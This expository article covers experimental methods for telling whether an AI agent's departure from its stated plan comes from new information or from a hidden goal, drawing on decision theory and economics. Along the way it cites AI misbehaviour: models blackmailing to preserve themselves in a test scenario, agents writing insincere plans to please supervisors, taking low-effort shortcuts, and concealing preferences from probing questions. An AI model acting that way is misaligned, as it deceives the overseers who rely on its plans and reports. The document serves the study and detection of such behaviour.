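# Controlled information interventions between an AI agent's plan and its action

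## What does a gap between an AI agent's plan and its action leave unexplained?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions. The model has learned from a large amount of text how to continue it. The program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or an ordering system. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The accumulated text is called the transcript. Many agents also write a plan before they act, and their supervisors read it to learn what the agent will do, but the agent sometimes does something else.

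In a controlled information intervention, an experimenter saves the agent's plan, changes what the agent observes before it acts, and checks whether the action changes too. The purpose is to find out whether an agent departed from its plan because it learned something useful or because it was pursuing a goal other than the one it stated.

Here, an observation is anything that reaches the model while it works, such as a search result, an email or an error message. A belief is what the agent takes to be true of its situation. The stated goal is the outcome the agent says it is working towards, usually the one in its instructions. For these experiments, it is enough to define belief pragmatically, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) do in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*: a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts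 what it does. We can use this definition even if talk of beliefs and goals seems too human for a program that continues text.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company tells an agent to buy a machine part at the lowest cost. Supplier A charges 100. Supplier B charges 90 with probability 0.3 and 120 with probability 0.7, and the agent knows these odds but not today's price. The parts are identical and arrive on the same day, so only price matters to the stated goal. The agent plans to buy from A, which is sensible given what it knows, since B will probably cost more. It then orders from B, perhaps after receiving a quote from B.

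The agent first plans, then observes, then acts. The plan record is what the agent says it will do, saved before anyone changes the information. A deviation is an action that differs from what the plan record prescribes for the situation the agent is in. An order from B is a deviation if the record contains only "buy from A", but an order from B at 90 follows the plan if the record is "buy from A unless B quotes less than 100". The second record is a contingent plan, which gives an action for each thing the agent might learn.

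Now suppose that a manager sees the unconditional plan and the order, and nothing else. At least six explanations fit:

- The agent learned that B was cheap today and took the better price. This is belief-driven revision, a change of action that new information makes reasonable for an agent whose goal has stayed the same.
- It wanted to favour B all along. Sending business to B would then be its alternative goal, the one the manager suspects behind the stated goal.
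- The plan was insincere. The agent wrote "A" because a reader would approve of it, and had no intention of ordering from A.
- It forgot the plan, perhaps because a great deal of other text had piled up before it came to order.
- It misread the quote, and took 120 for 90 or a delivery charge for the price.
- Its output varies at random, and on another run from the same point it would have ordered from A.

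Some of these explanations can be true together. An agent that favours B has a motive to write an insincere plan, but its plan could also be truthful if it would buy from A when it had no quote and nobody asked what it would do with one. The manager still needs to know which explanations hold, because they call for very different remedies. A clearer quote form would help an agent that misreads prices, but it would not change an agent's preference for B.

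An agent may depart from its plan for ordinary reasons, such as forgetting it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks, then gave each plan to a generic agent loop that did not enforce it. A rule-based checker passed a run if it contained every checkable step in the declared order, even with other actions in between. The pass rate ranged from 12 percent, for Gemma-4-26B on programming tasks, to 68 percent, for DeepSeek-V4 on one of two sets of web tasks. It fell steeply as plans got longer. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B passed 36.5 percent of the time with plans of four or five steps and 9.5 percent with six or seven. A change of goal is an unlikely explanation for that drop. But because the checker measures only the order of steps, a failure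 may mean that the agent lost track, that an observation gave it good reason to change course, or that the matching rules missed something.

Misreading is common too, at least with images. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines agents that split planning and acting between two roles. It reports that, with the same model in both roles, the planner and actor disagreed about the current state at a rate of 26.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 41.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When structured text replaced the screenshots, the rates dropped to 9.6 and 2.5 percent. A supplier's quote is closer to the text case, so the purchasing agent should misread less often, but even a small rate of misreading could produce an occasional order from B.

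An agent can also read its situation correctly and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they selected as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. They obtained the reports through separate queries, so the model had access to the information but may not have been using it when it chose. Similarly, the purchasing agent's correct answer to "what did B quote?" does not show that it used the price when placing the order.

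### Why the transcript does not settle it

Giving the manager the full transcript helps a little. If it contains no quote, the agent did not learn B's price from one. If it contains a quote of 120, a good price cannot be the reason for the order, but misreading, forgetting, chance and a preference for B all remain possible. A quote of 90 does not show why the agent chose B, because an agent that minimises cost and an agent that favours B would both order from B, and their transcripts may match word for word.

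Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to the relationship between beliefs, desires and actions. Knowing two of the three often allows a decent guess at the third. We can fairly safely assume that animals want food, safety and a mate, so an animal's actions reveal something about its beliefs. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are in doubt, so a single action is not enough to determine either.

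A single transcript also doesn't show how often the agent would take the same action. A language model defines a probability distribution over continuations, and a transcript is one sample from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one sample is therefore an inadequate basis for causal claims about a model's reasoning. An agent that orders from B in two runs out of a hundred could produce the manager's transcript, and so could one that does so in ninety-eight.

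Investigators have met this problem in practice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only a specified tool, but disobeyed when the tool was corrupted. This looked like possible deception, but it stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. The list was compiled to make an argument, so it can't be used to estimate how often such alarms are false. Investigation does not always find a benign explanation. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on methods for establishing whether malign intent lies behind a worrying action, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a real disposition towards less effort.

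Asking the agent may not explain the gap, because its answer is more output from the same model and may have little to do with what produced the action. *Why did my model do that*, another Alignment Forum post, describes a test in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding pitch for a company whose main client turned out to use the product for mass surveillance. The model raised the alarm in 65 percent of runs, and its justifications for its actions included many motives at once. The investigators then removed the possible reasons from the documents one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 percent, roughly three times the effect of any other single removal, even though ethics was not the most common reason in the model's justifications.

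Macar and colleagues found a wider gap between the reasons a model states and the causes of its decision. In the scenario they studied, models blackmail someone, and their written reasoning includes statements that their own survival is important. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning from selected points, a hundred times per sentence, and compared the decisions when a sentence's content did not appear in the rest of the text. The statements about survival made almost no difference. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence, which is some reason to treat a plan as better evidence of what caused a decision than a stated motive.

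Plans can be very accurate. In the auction experiments of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), agents sometimes named a dollar amount in their plan, and their bids matched it almost exactly. The correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 in four families of models, with an average gap of less than a dollar. A single bid gives an agent little opportunity to depart from its plan. So an agent's words deserve some trust in some tasks, but the manager cannot tell from one transcript whether the purchase is such a task.

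Tools for reading a model's internal activity have not yet removed the need for experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested explanations of them by editing the prompt and sampling the model again. They then asked other AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on elaborate deception.

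### The basic design

The same approach applies to the gap between plan and action, in four steps.

1. Record the plan. The experimenter asks the agent what it will do and saves the answer before changing any information.
2. Save the transcript at that point, along with the state of any files and tools the agent is using.
3. Continue it under different observations. In some continuations B quotes 90, in others 120, and in others the agent receives a message with no bearing on price.
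4. Compare the actions.

The information intervention is the change the experimenter makes in step three. A condition is one version of the observations, given to one group of runs. The continuations are called branched runs because they start from the same saved transcript and differ only in the next observation.

The comparison is informative because the two branches share a history. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) explains the logic for a physics simulation, with no plans involved. If an experimenter saves the simulation's state, restores it twice and disturbs one copy, any later difference between the copies is an effect of the disturbance. A language model usually samples its output at random, so two branches can differ even when the observations are the same. The experimenter therefore has to run each condition many times and compare how often the agent orders from B.

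*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the message history and copies of the file system as the minimum to save, and warns that even these may not be enough to reproduce an incident if the agent dealt with live outside services. For example, a real supplier's website may show a different price on the second visit. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the missing replies, though the agent might notice that the supplier is simulated.

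If the agent orders from B when the quote is 90, but keeps to A when the quote is 120 or the message is irrelevant, its actions respond to the information as its stated goal requires. The change of plan is then most naturally read as belief-driven revision. If the agent orders from B whatever message arrives, the order at 90 doesn't help distinguish the stated goal from the alternative, because both recommend B at that price. The quote of 120 does help, because it is a diagnostic observation, one after which the two goals call for different actions. The order from B after the irrelevant message is also informative, because it is residual deviation, meaning deviation that remains when the agent has learned nothing relevant to its stated goal.

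Even residual deviation can have innocent causes. The experimenter has to compare it with baseline inconsistency, which is how often the agent contradicts its own plan when asked for it again with nothing changed, and has to check separately that the agent still had the plan available and read the message correctly. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to grade agents' transcripts, with one score for following the plan and another that covers the interpretation of tool outputs. The graders found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked in a set of test transcripts. Such grading helps to locate a misread quote, but the experimenter has to change the quote to learn what the agent would have done with a different one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that research on deception and other forms of misalignment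 uses too few causal interventions, which leads researchers to read too much into behaviour.

Comparing an agent's plan with its action may not be enough to identify its goal. In principle, an observer who can design environments and watch an agent in them can identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well past behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if a model of the world guides its actions.

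The four-step design addresses an easier question because it starts with two candidate goals and needs only observations that distinguish between them. If the agent orders from B at 120 in run after run, with the price correctly read and the plan still in view, then lowest cost is a poor description of its goal. The agent may be favouring B, avoiding A, or following some rule about suppliers that nobody considered, and the orders alone can't show which.

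## When should an agent with a fixed goal change its plan?

Before comparing branches, the experimenter has to know what an agent that kept its stated goal would do after each message. The usual tool for this is expected-utility theory, which *Normative vs. Positive Models* (Maskin, 2015) dates to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, with precursors in the eighteenth century. A utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

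Write s for a state of the world, such as "B is cheap today", P(s) for the probability the agent gives that state when it plans, and U(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state. The agent plans the action with the largest value of

Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Then an observation o arrives. The agent replaces P(s) with P(s | o), the probability of s given o, and takes the action with the largest value of

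Σ P(s | o) × U(a, s).

A fixed goal means that the function U is the same in both lines. Only the probabilities change, following Bayes' rule: P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o).

Suppose the message is irrelevant, meaning the agent was equally likely to receive it in every state. Then P(o | s) equals P(o), Bayes' rule gives P(s | o) = P(s), and the two sums are identical. Unless two actions were tied for the highest sum, the agent does what it planned. A relevant message changes the sums, but it changes the action only if it shifts the agent's belief enough to give a different action the highest sum.

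### The threshold in the purchasing example

The agent was given a 0.3 probability that B is cheap, so B's expected price is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 120 = 111. This is more than A's 100, so the agent plans to buy from A. If q is the agent's current probability that B is cheap, B's expected price is 120 − 30q, which falls below 100 when q exceeds 2/3. The agent starts at 0.3, so it should switch only if it gets quite strong evidence that B is cheap.

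Suppose B sends a provisional quote that says only "low" or "high" and matches the day's actual price 80 percent of the time, whether that price is low or high. Out of 100 days, B is cheap on 30, and the quote is "low" on 24 of them. B is expensive on 70, and the quote is wrongly "low" on 14 of them. A "low" quote is therefore correct on 24 days out of 38, which raises the agent's probability that B is cheap from 0.30 to about 0.63, still below the 2/3 needed to switch. If the quote is right 90 percent of the time, "low" is correct on 27 days and wrong on 7, so the probability is about 0.79 and the agent should switch. The break-even accuracy is about 82 percent.

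| What the agent receives | Probability that B is cheap | B's expected price | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an irrelevant message | 0.30 | 111 | A |
| "Low", right 80% of the time | 0.63 | 101.1 | A |
| "Low", right 90% of the time | 0.79 | 96.2 | B |
| Exact quote of 90 | 1 | 90 | B |
| Exact quote of 120 | 0 | 120 | A |

An agent that keeps to A after the 80 percent quote has therefore not ignored the evidence. Switching would be a mistake that loses about 1 on average, and a small arithmetic error could explain it. This makes observations near the threshold poor tests.

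The 2/3 threshold also assumes that the agent cares equally about every unit of money. Suppose it counts each unit above 100 twice because overspending causes trouble with the budget. The threshold then rises to 0.8, and the 90 percent quote, at 0.79, no longer justifies a switch. The experimenter can ask the agent about its attitude to risk or use exact quotes. Exact quotes remove the risk, so any agent that prefers a lower price makes the same choice.

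### What the information is worth

With an exact quote, the agent should switch to B on the 30 percent of days when B is cheap. It then pays 90 on those days and 100 on the rest, an average of 97. Without the quote it pays 100, so the quote is worth 3. The 90 percent provisional quote lowers the average to 98.7, so it is worth 1.3. The 80 percent quote is worth nothing because the agent orders from A either way. In this model, information that cannot change the action has no value, however much it changes the agent's beliefs.

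We can run the same calculation on contingent plans. If an exact quote is on its way, the agent has four of them to choose from:

- Buy from A whatever the quote, at an expected cost of 100.
- Buy from B whatever the quote, at 111.
- Buy from B at 90 and from A at 120, at 97.
- Buy from A at 90 and from B at 120, at 114.

The cheapest contingent plan prescribes, for each quote, the order that will look best once that quote arrives. The same holds generally for agents that maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. The expected utility of a contingent plan is a sum with one term for each possible observation, so maximising each term maximises the total. The agent's preferences among contingent plans therefore agree with its preferences once one of the contingencies occurs, a property economists call dynamic consistency.

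Under dynamic consistency, a contingent plan is a much stricter standard than an unconditional one. An agent that has recorded "buy from B at 90 and from A at 120" has already taken both quotes into account, so neither gives it a reason to change the plan.

### How often should the plan change?

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction on average. Its later probability, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its present one, because Σ P(o) × P(s | o) adds up the ways s can be true and so equals P(s). With the 90 percent quote, the agent expects "low" with probability 0.34 and "high" with probability 0.66. A "low" quote would raise its probability that B is cheap to 0.79, and a "high" quote would lower it to about 0.05. The weighted average is the original 0.3. If the agent expected to become more confident on average that B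 was cheap, it should already be more confident.

This lets the experimenter check whether the agent's own probabilities are consistent. At planning time, before an exact quote arrives, the experimenter asks the agent how likely B is to be cheap and how likely the agent is to end up ordering from B. Both answers should be 0.3. If the agent answers 0.3 for the price and 0.05 for the order, its answers contradict each other.

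The experimenter then compares the stated probability with the orders in the branched runs, weighting each condition by the probability the agent gave it. The weighting is needed because the raw share of switches depends on how many runs the experimenter assigns to each quote. If half the runs receive a quote of 90, a perfect cost-minimiser switches in half the runs. Suppose the agent orders from B in every run at 90 and in 40 percent of runs at 120. The weighted rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, almost twice the rate of 0.3 that the agent's probabilities imply.

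An agent that sometimes misreads a quote is in the same position as one given a provisional quote, so the same calculation applies. The agent should switch only when its probability reaches at least 2/3. That probability must average 0.3, so it can reach 2/3 at most 45 percent of the time (0.45 × 2/3 = 0.3), and only if it is zero in every other case. This limit holds however unreliable the agent's reading is, provided the agent knows how unreliable it is. An agent that switches 58 percent of the time is therefore misreading quotes without allowing for it, does not believe the odds it stated, or is not minimising expected cost.

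These averages hold under the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If B is actually cheap on 60 days out of 100, a cost-minimiser that gets exact quotes will switch to B on those 60 days, whatever it believed at the start. In the purchasing example, the company supplies the odds, and the experimenter can make sure they are true.

### Preferences that do not fit the model

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent with other preferences can abandon a plan even if it has learned nothing relevant and has no hidden goal.

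Suppose an order needs budget approval, which has a 25 percent chance of being granted. If it is granted, the agent chooses between supplier C, which saves the company 30 for certain, and supplier D, which has an 80 percent chance of saving 40 and otherwise saves nothing. Before the approval, C offers a 25 percent chance of saving 30 and D offers a 20 percent chance of saving 40. An agent that puts special weight on certainty may prefer D, because neither saving is certain and D's is larger. It records the plan "if approved, order from D". When the approval arrives, C's saving becomes certain, so the agent orders from C instead.

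Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, which is a version of the Allais paradox. If saving nothing has zero utility, preferring D before the approval means that 0.20 × U(40) > 0.25 × U(30). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × U(40) > U(30), which means preferring D after the approval too. The experimenter would record a residual deviation even though the approval gave no information about either supplier and the agent wanted savings throughout.

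Peter Hammond, another economist, proved in the 1980s that the conflict is general. An agent must maximise expected utility if it is dynamically consistent and also ignores, at each decision, whatever can no longer happen. An agent with different preferences must give up one of these two properties, and the agent in the budget example gives up consistency. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) replied that such an agent can stay consistent if it keeps counting the risks it has run after they are over. The agent in the example came through a 75 percent chance of saving nothing. If it keeps counting that risk, it still ranks D above C and carries out its plan.

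Unusual preferences need not produce deviation. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated*, an experimental study of people, distinguishes three ways of handling preferences that would otherwise reverse. A naive agent ignores the coming reversal, so it plans D but orders C, and it is the only one of the three that deviates from its plan. A resolute agent plans D and orders it. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will want C and plans C from the start.

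The experimenter can also design the test to avoid this problem. The reversal in the budget example requires one risk to be resolved between the plan and the action while others remain. In the purchasing example, an irrelevant message resolves no risk and leaves the same two options, so an agent that prefers certainty has no reason to change its choice. After an exact quote of 120, the agent chooses between paying 100 and paying 120, so a preference for certainty cannot explain an order from B at that price.

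Some goals do not fully rank the options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how this can disrupt a plan. In its example, Kay finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. They are not equally good either, because then adding a seventh day would make the holiday better than the course, and it does not. Similarly, if the company asks its agent to weigh price against suppliers' working conditions but doesn't say how to trade one off against the other, the agent could plan to buy from supplier A and then order from supplier B, and both choices would be acceptable under its goal.

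An agent's preferences may also be circular. If it compares suppliers two at a time on price and quality, it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so its order depends on which pair it compared last. Preferences can reverse simply because time passes, as people's do when a small reward comes close. The experimenter can handle both cases by keeping the list of suppliers and the delay the same in every condition and choosing a goal with a single measure. The purchasing example has a single measure because the parts and delivery dates are identical. Few real assignments are this simple, and when the goal doesn't rank two options, switching between them isn't evidence that the agent has another goal.

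The model also assumes that the plan matters only through the action it leads to. That assumption fails in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. Something similar can happen when a supervisor reads an agent's plans and rewards the ones that look good. The agent then has a reason to write such a plan but no reason to follow it, even if its goal is fixed and it learns nothing new.

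### Plans that are meant to resist reconsideration

In the model, the agent recalculates the best action after every message. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people commit to plans partly so that they can stop deliberating, because their time and attention are limited. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this idea to artificial agents and proposed a design in which existing plans limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

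Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a design in which a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, so the agent normally never considers them. A separate component, the filter override, can send a discarded option to deliberation anyway. The agent is then reconsidering its plan, but it revises the plan only if it judges the option to be better. The override must use less computation than deliberation does, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. That limit also means the override misses some good options and lets through some options that turn out to be no better than the plan.

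In one early version, the agent considered an option only when its score beat the current target's by more than a set margin. With a margin of 5, the purchasing agent orders from A after a "low" from the 90 percent quote, because B is better by only 3.8 on average and the agent never considers it. After an exact quote of 90, B is better by 10, and the agent switches. An experimenter who expected a switch at 3.8 would correctly conclude that the agent had ignored relevant information, but the agent's goal is still lowest cost, and it has accepted a small loss to avoid constant deliberation.

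Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the environment. Cariani reports simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which an agent moves around a grid and collects points from targets that appear and disappear. When the grid changed slowly, agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did best, because they wasted no time reconsidering. When it changed very fast, the best agents reconsidered at every step. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge later let the agent choose its own reconsideration policy while running, to suit the current state of the environment. Such an agent might keep its plan in one condition and reconsider it in another, even though its goal is the same in both.

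Designers have defined several degrees of commitment. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specified an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, did this for agents with separate beliefs, desires and intentions, the three states that the initials BDI stand for, and described three strategies:

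- Under blind commitment, the agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it. It would keep trying to buy from A after A had closed down.
- Under single-minded commitment, the agent also gives up an intention when it no longer believes that success is possible. It would abandon A if A closed, but a better price from B would make no difference.
- Under open-minded commitment, the agent keeps an intention only as long as the thing intended is still one of its goals. If it wanted to buy from A only while A was cheapest, a quote of 90 would release it.

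An agent can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it may change its goal but does not reconsider a means once it has chosen one. If this agent were told to minimise cost and had committed to A, it would turn down B at 90.

If commitment makes sense because deliberation takes time and computation, the purchasing agent has a weak excuse for keeping its plan, since comparing two prices takes very little of either. The excuse is much stronger in the middle of a long programming task, where changing approach may mean rethinking dozens of files. A language-model agent may also lack a filter like the one Bratman and his colleagues designed. Its plan is often just text in the transcript, and only experiments can show how strongly that text constrains what the agent does next.

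Commitment can explain why an agent keeps to its plan when it should switch, but it makes an unprompted departure harder to explain. If an agent plans to buy from A, turns down B at 90 and then orders from B after an irrelevant message, reluctance to reconsider can't explain the order. To test whether an agent is keeping to A only because it planned to, an experimenter can send the same quote from B to new runs in which the agent never made a plan. If the agent orders from B at 90 in those runs but keeps to A in the runs with a plan, the plan is stopping it from switching. If it chooses A in both, it may be avoiding B for some other reason.

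Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent should sometimes carry out a plan even when another action would serve its aims better. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that, in the toxin puzzle, a person who did well to form the intention to drink the toxin should drink it. This conclusion is far from widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is central even in ordinary cases of temptation. If someone stops writing a memo to browse the web, one more second of browsing does no harm, but enough seconds will ruin the memo. On their account, the person only has to stop browsing in time, with or without a plan to stop at a particular moment.

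Their point affects any test of a loosely stated goal. If the company asks its agent to "keep spending reasonable this year", one order from B at 120 does not violate the goal, and the agent need not have planned for it. The experimenter would have to look at total spending over many orders. The goal "buy this part at the lowest cost" avoids this problem because a single order can satisfy or violate it.

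### Can behaviour reveal the goal at all?

Every calculation above combined a goal with an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the agent does in each situation. The observer knows the policy and wants to recover the planner and reward function that produced it.

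Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from B at 90 and from A otherwise, in every run. It may be minimising cost competently, or it may be trying to spend as much as possible and always choosing the worst means. It may have no goal and follow a fixed rule, or its goal may be to place these particular orders for their own sake. All four descriptions predict the same order after every message, so no information intervention can distinguish them.

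Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description of an agent does not help to find the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Descriptions such as "follows this fixed rule" are among the shortest that fit. Reversing both the reward and the planner, which redescribes a competent miser as an incompetent spendthrift, adds almost nothing to the length. They also argue, less formally, that the description people would find reasonable is longer than these degenerate ones because it must detail the agent's particular biases.

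One of their examples resembles the experiments discussed here. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. He has been betting as if he had it, but Alice calls. She may be calling because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She may also be calling because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win big, and has concluded from his manner that he will. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that with a real person we could find out which by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew what Bob held. If she knew his hand was weaker, she would have reason to call if she wanted the money, but to fold if she wanted to charm him. Her choice is diagnostic because we assume that she chooses sensibly given what she wants. They add that judging other people already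 involves many assumptions of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. We cannot infer them from behaviour alone, and people must share many of them, since they so often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. The pragmatic definition of belief that Smith and colleagues use also contains one, because it treats the system as a rational agent from the start.

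The experiments are still useful given the theorem, but their conclusions depend on assumptions. An experimenter testing the purchasing agent assumes that the agent can tell which of two clear prices is lower, that it uses this ability when ordering, and that it is about equally competent in every condition. The experimenter can check the ability by asking the agent to compare prices in separate runs, and can check its use by telling the agent to buy at the highest price and seeing whether the orders reverse. A sceptic could still explain all the results with a planner that compares prices correctly when asked, follows the instruction to overspend, and fails only when it is told to save money and the dearer supplier is B. This account fits the evidence as well as "the agent favours B" does, and it would give the company the same reason to keep the agent away from its orders.

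## How is the plan recorded before the information changes?

The kind of plan an experimenter records depends on how they ask the purchasing agent for it. "Which supplier will you order from?" produces a single action. "List your steps" produces a sequence, such as asking B for a quote, checking the delivery date and ordering from A. "What will you do after each message you might receive?" produces a contingent plan. The choice of question determines which later orders count as deviations from the plan and how much the experimenter can infer from a deviation.

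### One action, a sequence or a contingent plan

A plan recorded only as "buy from A" is ambiguous, because the agent may have meant "from A, whatever happens" or "from A, as things stand". If the agent then orders from B when B quotes 90, the experimenter needs the other conditions to interpret the order. If the recorded plan is "buy from A unless B quotes below 100", an order from B at 90 follows the plan and an order from B at 120 contradicts it.

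A contingent plan helps the experimenter interpret a switch only in the cases it covers. This one doesn't cover a provisional quote of "low" or a rise in A's price, so a switch after either message would be as ambiguous as before. In a simple laboratory game, the experimenter can list everything that might happen. But an agent with a web browser could receive almost anything, so the experimenter has to group the possibilities: B quotes below 100, B quotes 100 or more, B sends no quote, or something else happens. In the last case, the agent might sensibly plan to ask the manager.

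A sequence shows where a departure began. If the agent planned to ask B for a quote and never did, it departed from its plan before it learned any price. But agents keep to longer sequences less often. On Mind2Web, one of the sets of web tasks that Oota and colleagues used, 62 to 73 percent of runs kept to the declared order when plans were shortest, depending on the model. When plans had more than ten steps, 4 to 11 percent did.

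Long plans are also hard to score. Oota and colleagues had two people independently judge whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 runs of household tasks. The judges' agreement was 0.35 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. With agreement this low, the number of deviations depends heavily on who counts them. When the plan names one supplier for each kind of message, a program can compare that name with the one on the order.

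### What economists found when they asked people for contingent plans

Economists call this way of collecting decisions the strategy method. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) traces it to a 1967 article by Reinhard Selten. Experimenters had previously used a "protocol method", in which people made each decision as it came up and wrote down their reasons. Selten instead let people play a game until they understood it and then had them write a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most experiments now use a shorter version, in which each participant states a choice for every situation that might arise and the experimenter applies the one that fits what happens.

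The method yields decisions about rare events. In one game that Brandts and Charness describe, the first player could either take a fixed payment for both players or let the second player decide. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player decide, but the experimenters had all 66 second players' decisions because they had asked in advance. This advantage matters less with an AI agent because the experimenter can produce a rare quote in as many branched runs as needed. This research is more useful for its comparison of planned choices with live ones, which people make once they know what has happened.

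Standard game theory predicts that choices planned in advance will match live choices. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons, of which 16 showed no difference, 4 showed a difference and 9 gave mixed results. The clearest exception was punishment. In one experiment, people could give up a small sum to punish a partner who had acted selfishly. 42 percent did so when facing an actual selfish act, but nobody did when planning for one in advance. All five studies that allowed this comparison found more punishment or rejection in live choices.

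Many of these experiments used different people for the two methods, so they compare averages, which can hide what individuals do. In a game about entering a market, for example, the average number of entrants was nearly the same under both methods although individuals behaved differently. The closest parallel to an agent's plan and action comes from experiments in which the same person did both. The survey reports several:

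| Task | How often a person's choice differed from their own plan |
|---|---|
| Insuring money against a loss | 2 of 63 people |
| Accepting or refusing a proposed split of money | 5.9% of decisions |
| Deciding when to stop searching for a better price | 8.2% of decisions |
| Cooperating with the next player in a chain | 3 of 31 choices (9.7%) |
| The same, after the experimenter recommended a strategy | 8 of 30 choices (26.7%) |
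| Returning money to a partner | 12 of 80 people (15%) |

These plans already covered the events that followed, so new information does not explain the differences, and there is no reason to suspect hidden goals. People evidently contradict their own contingent plans some of the time, and an experimenter should expect some of this from an AI agent too. The true rates may be higher, because people may dislike changing an answer they have given, and in the last experiment they had to pay a small fee to do so.

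The recommended strategy was to cooperate until another player failed to, and then never cooperate again. People who adopted it often resumed cooperating anyway. With about thirty choices in each group, the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to hint at the plan the experimenter wants, because an agent may readily write down a suggested plan and then not follow it.

Planning can also make people more careful. In *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, people rewarded cooperation and rejected unfair offers about equally often whether they planned their responses in advance or responded directly. But when they planned, they were less likely to reward a partner who had let them down or to reject a fair offer, choices the paper interprets as mistakes. If agents behave similarly, some of their deviations from their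 plans will be errors they avoided when planning but made when acting.

Economists still disagree about how far to trust the method. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) argue that it can be severely biased, because the theoretical reason to expect planned and live choices to match applies only to the money at stake, and participants may care about other things. Brandts and Charness quote an older objection from the economist Alvin Roth that people who must submit a whole strategy think about each situation differently than they would if they met it during play.

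Roth's objection is especially relevant to an agent with a hidden preference. The agent may not have planned for a particular price until the experimenter asks, "What will you do if B quotes 120?" The question also draws attention to the one price at which a preference for B would show, so an agent that wanted to conceal the preference could easily work out which answer looks good. The contingent question gives a clearer standard for judging the action, but it may create or distort the plan it is meant to record. An open question put to a separate copy of the agent avoids this risk, but its answer will be vaguer.

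### Plans that the experimenter supplies

The experimenter can also write the plan and give it to the agent. The experimenter can then keep the plan identical in every run, or change a single phrase, to measure how strongly its text controls the action, but an assigned plan doesn't reveal what the agent intended.

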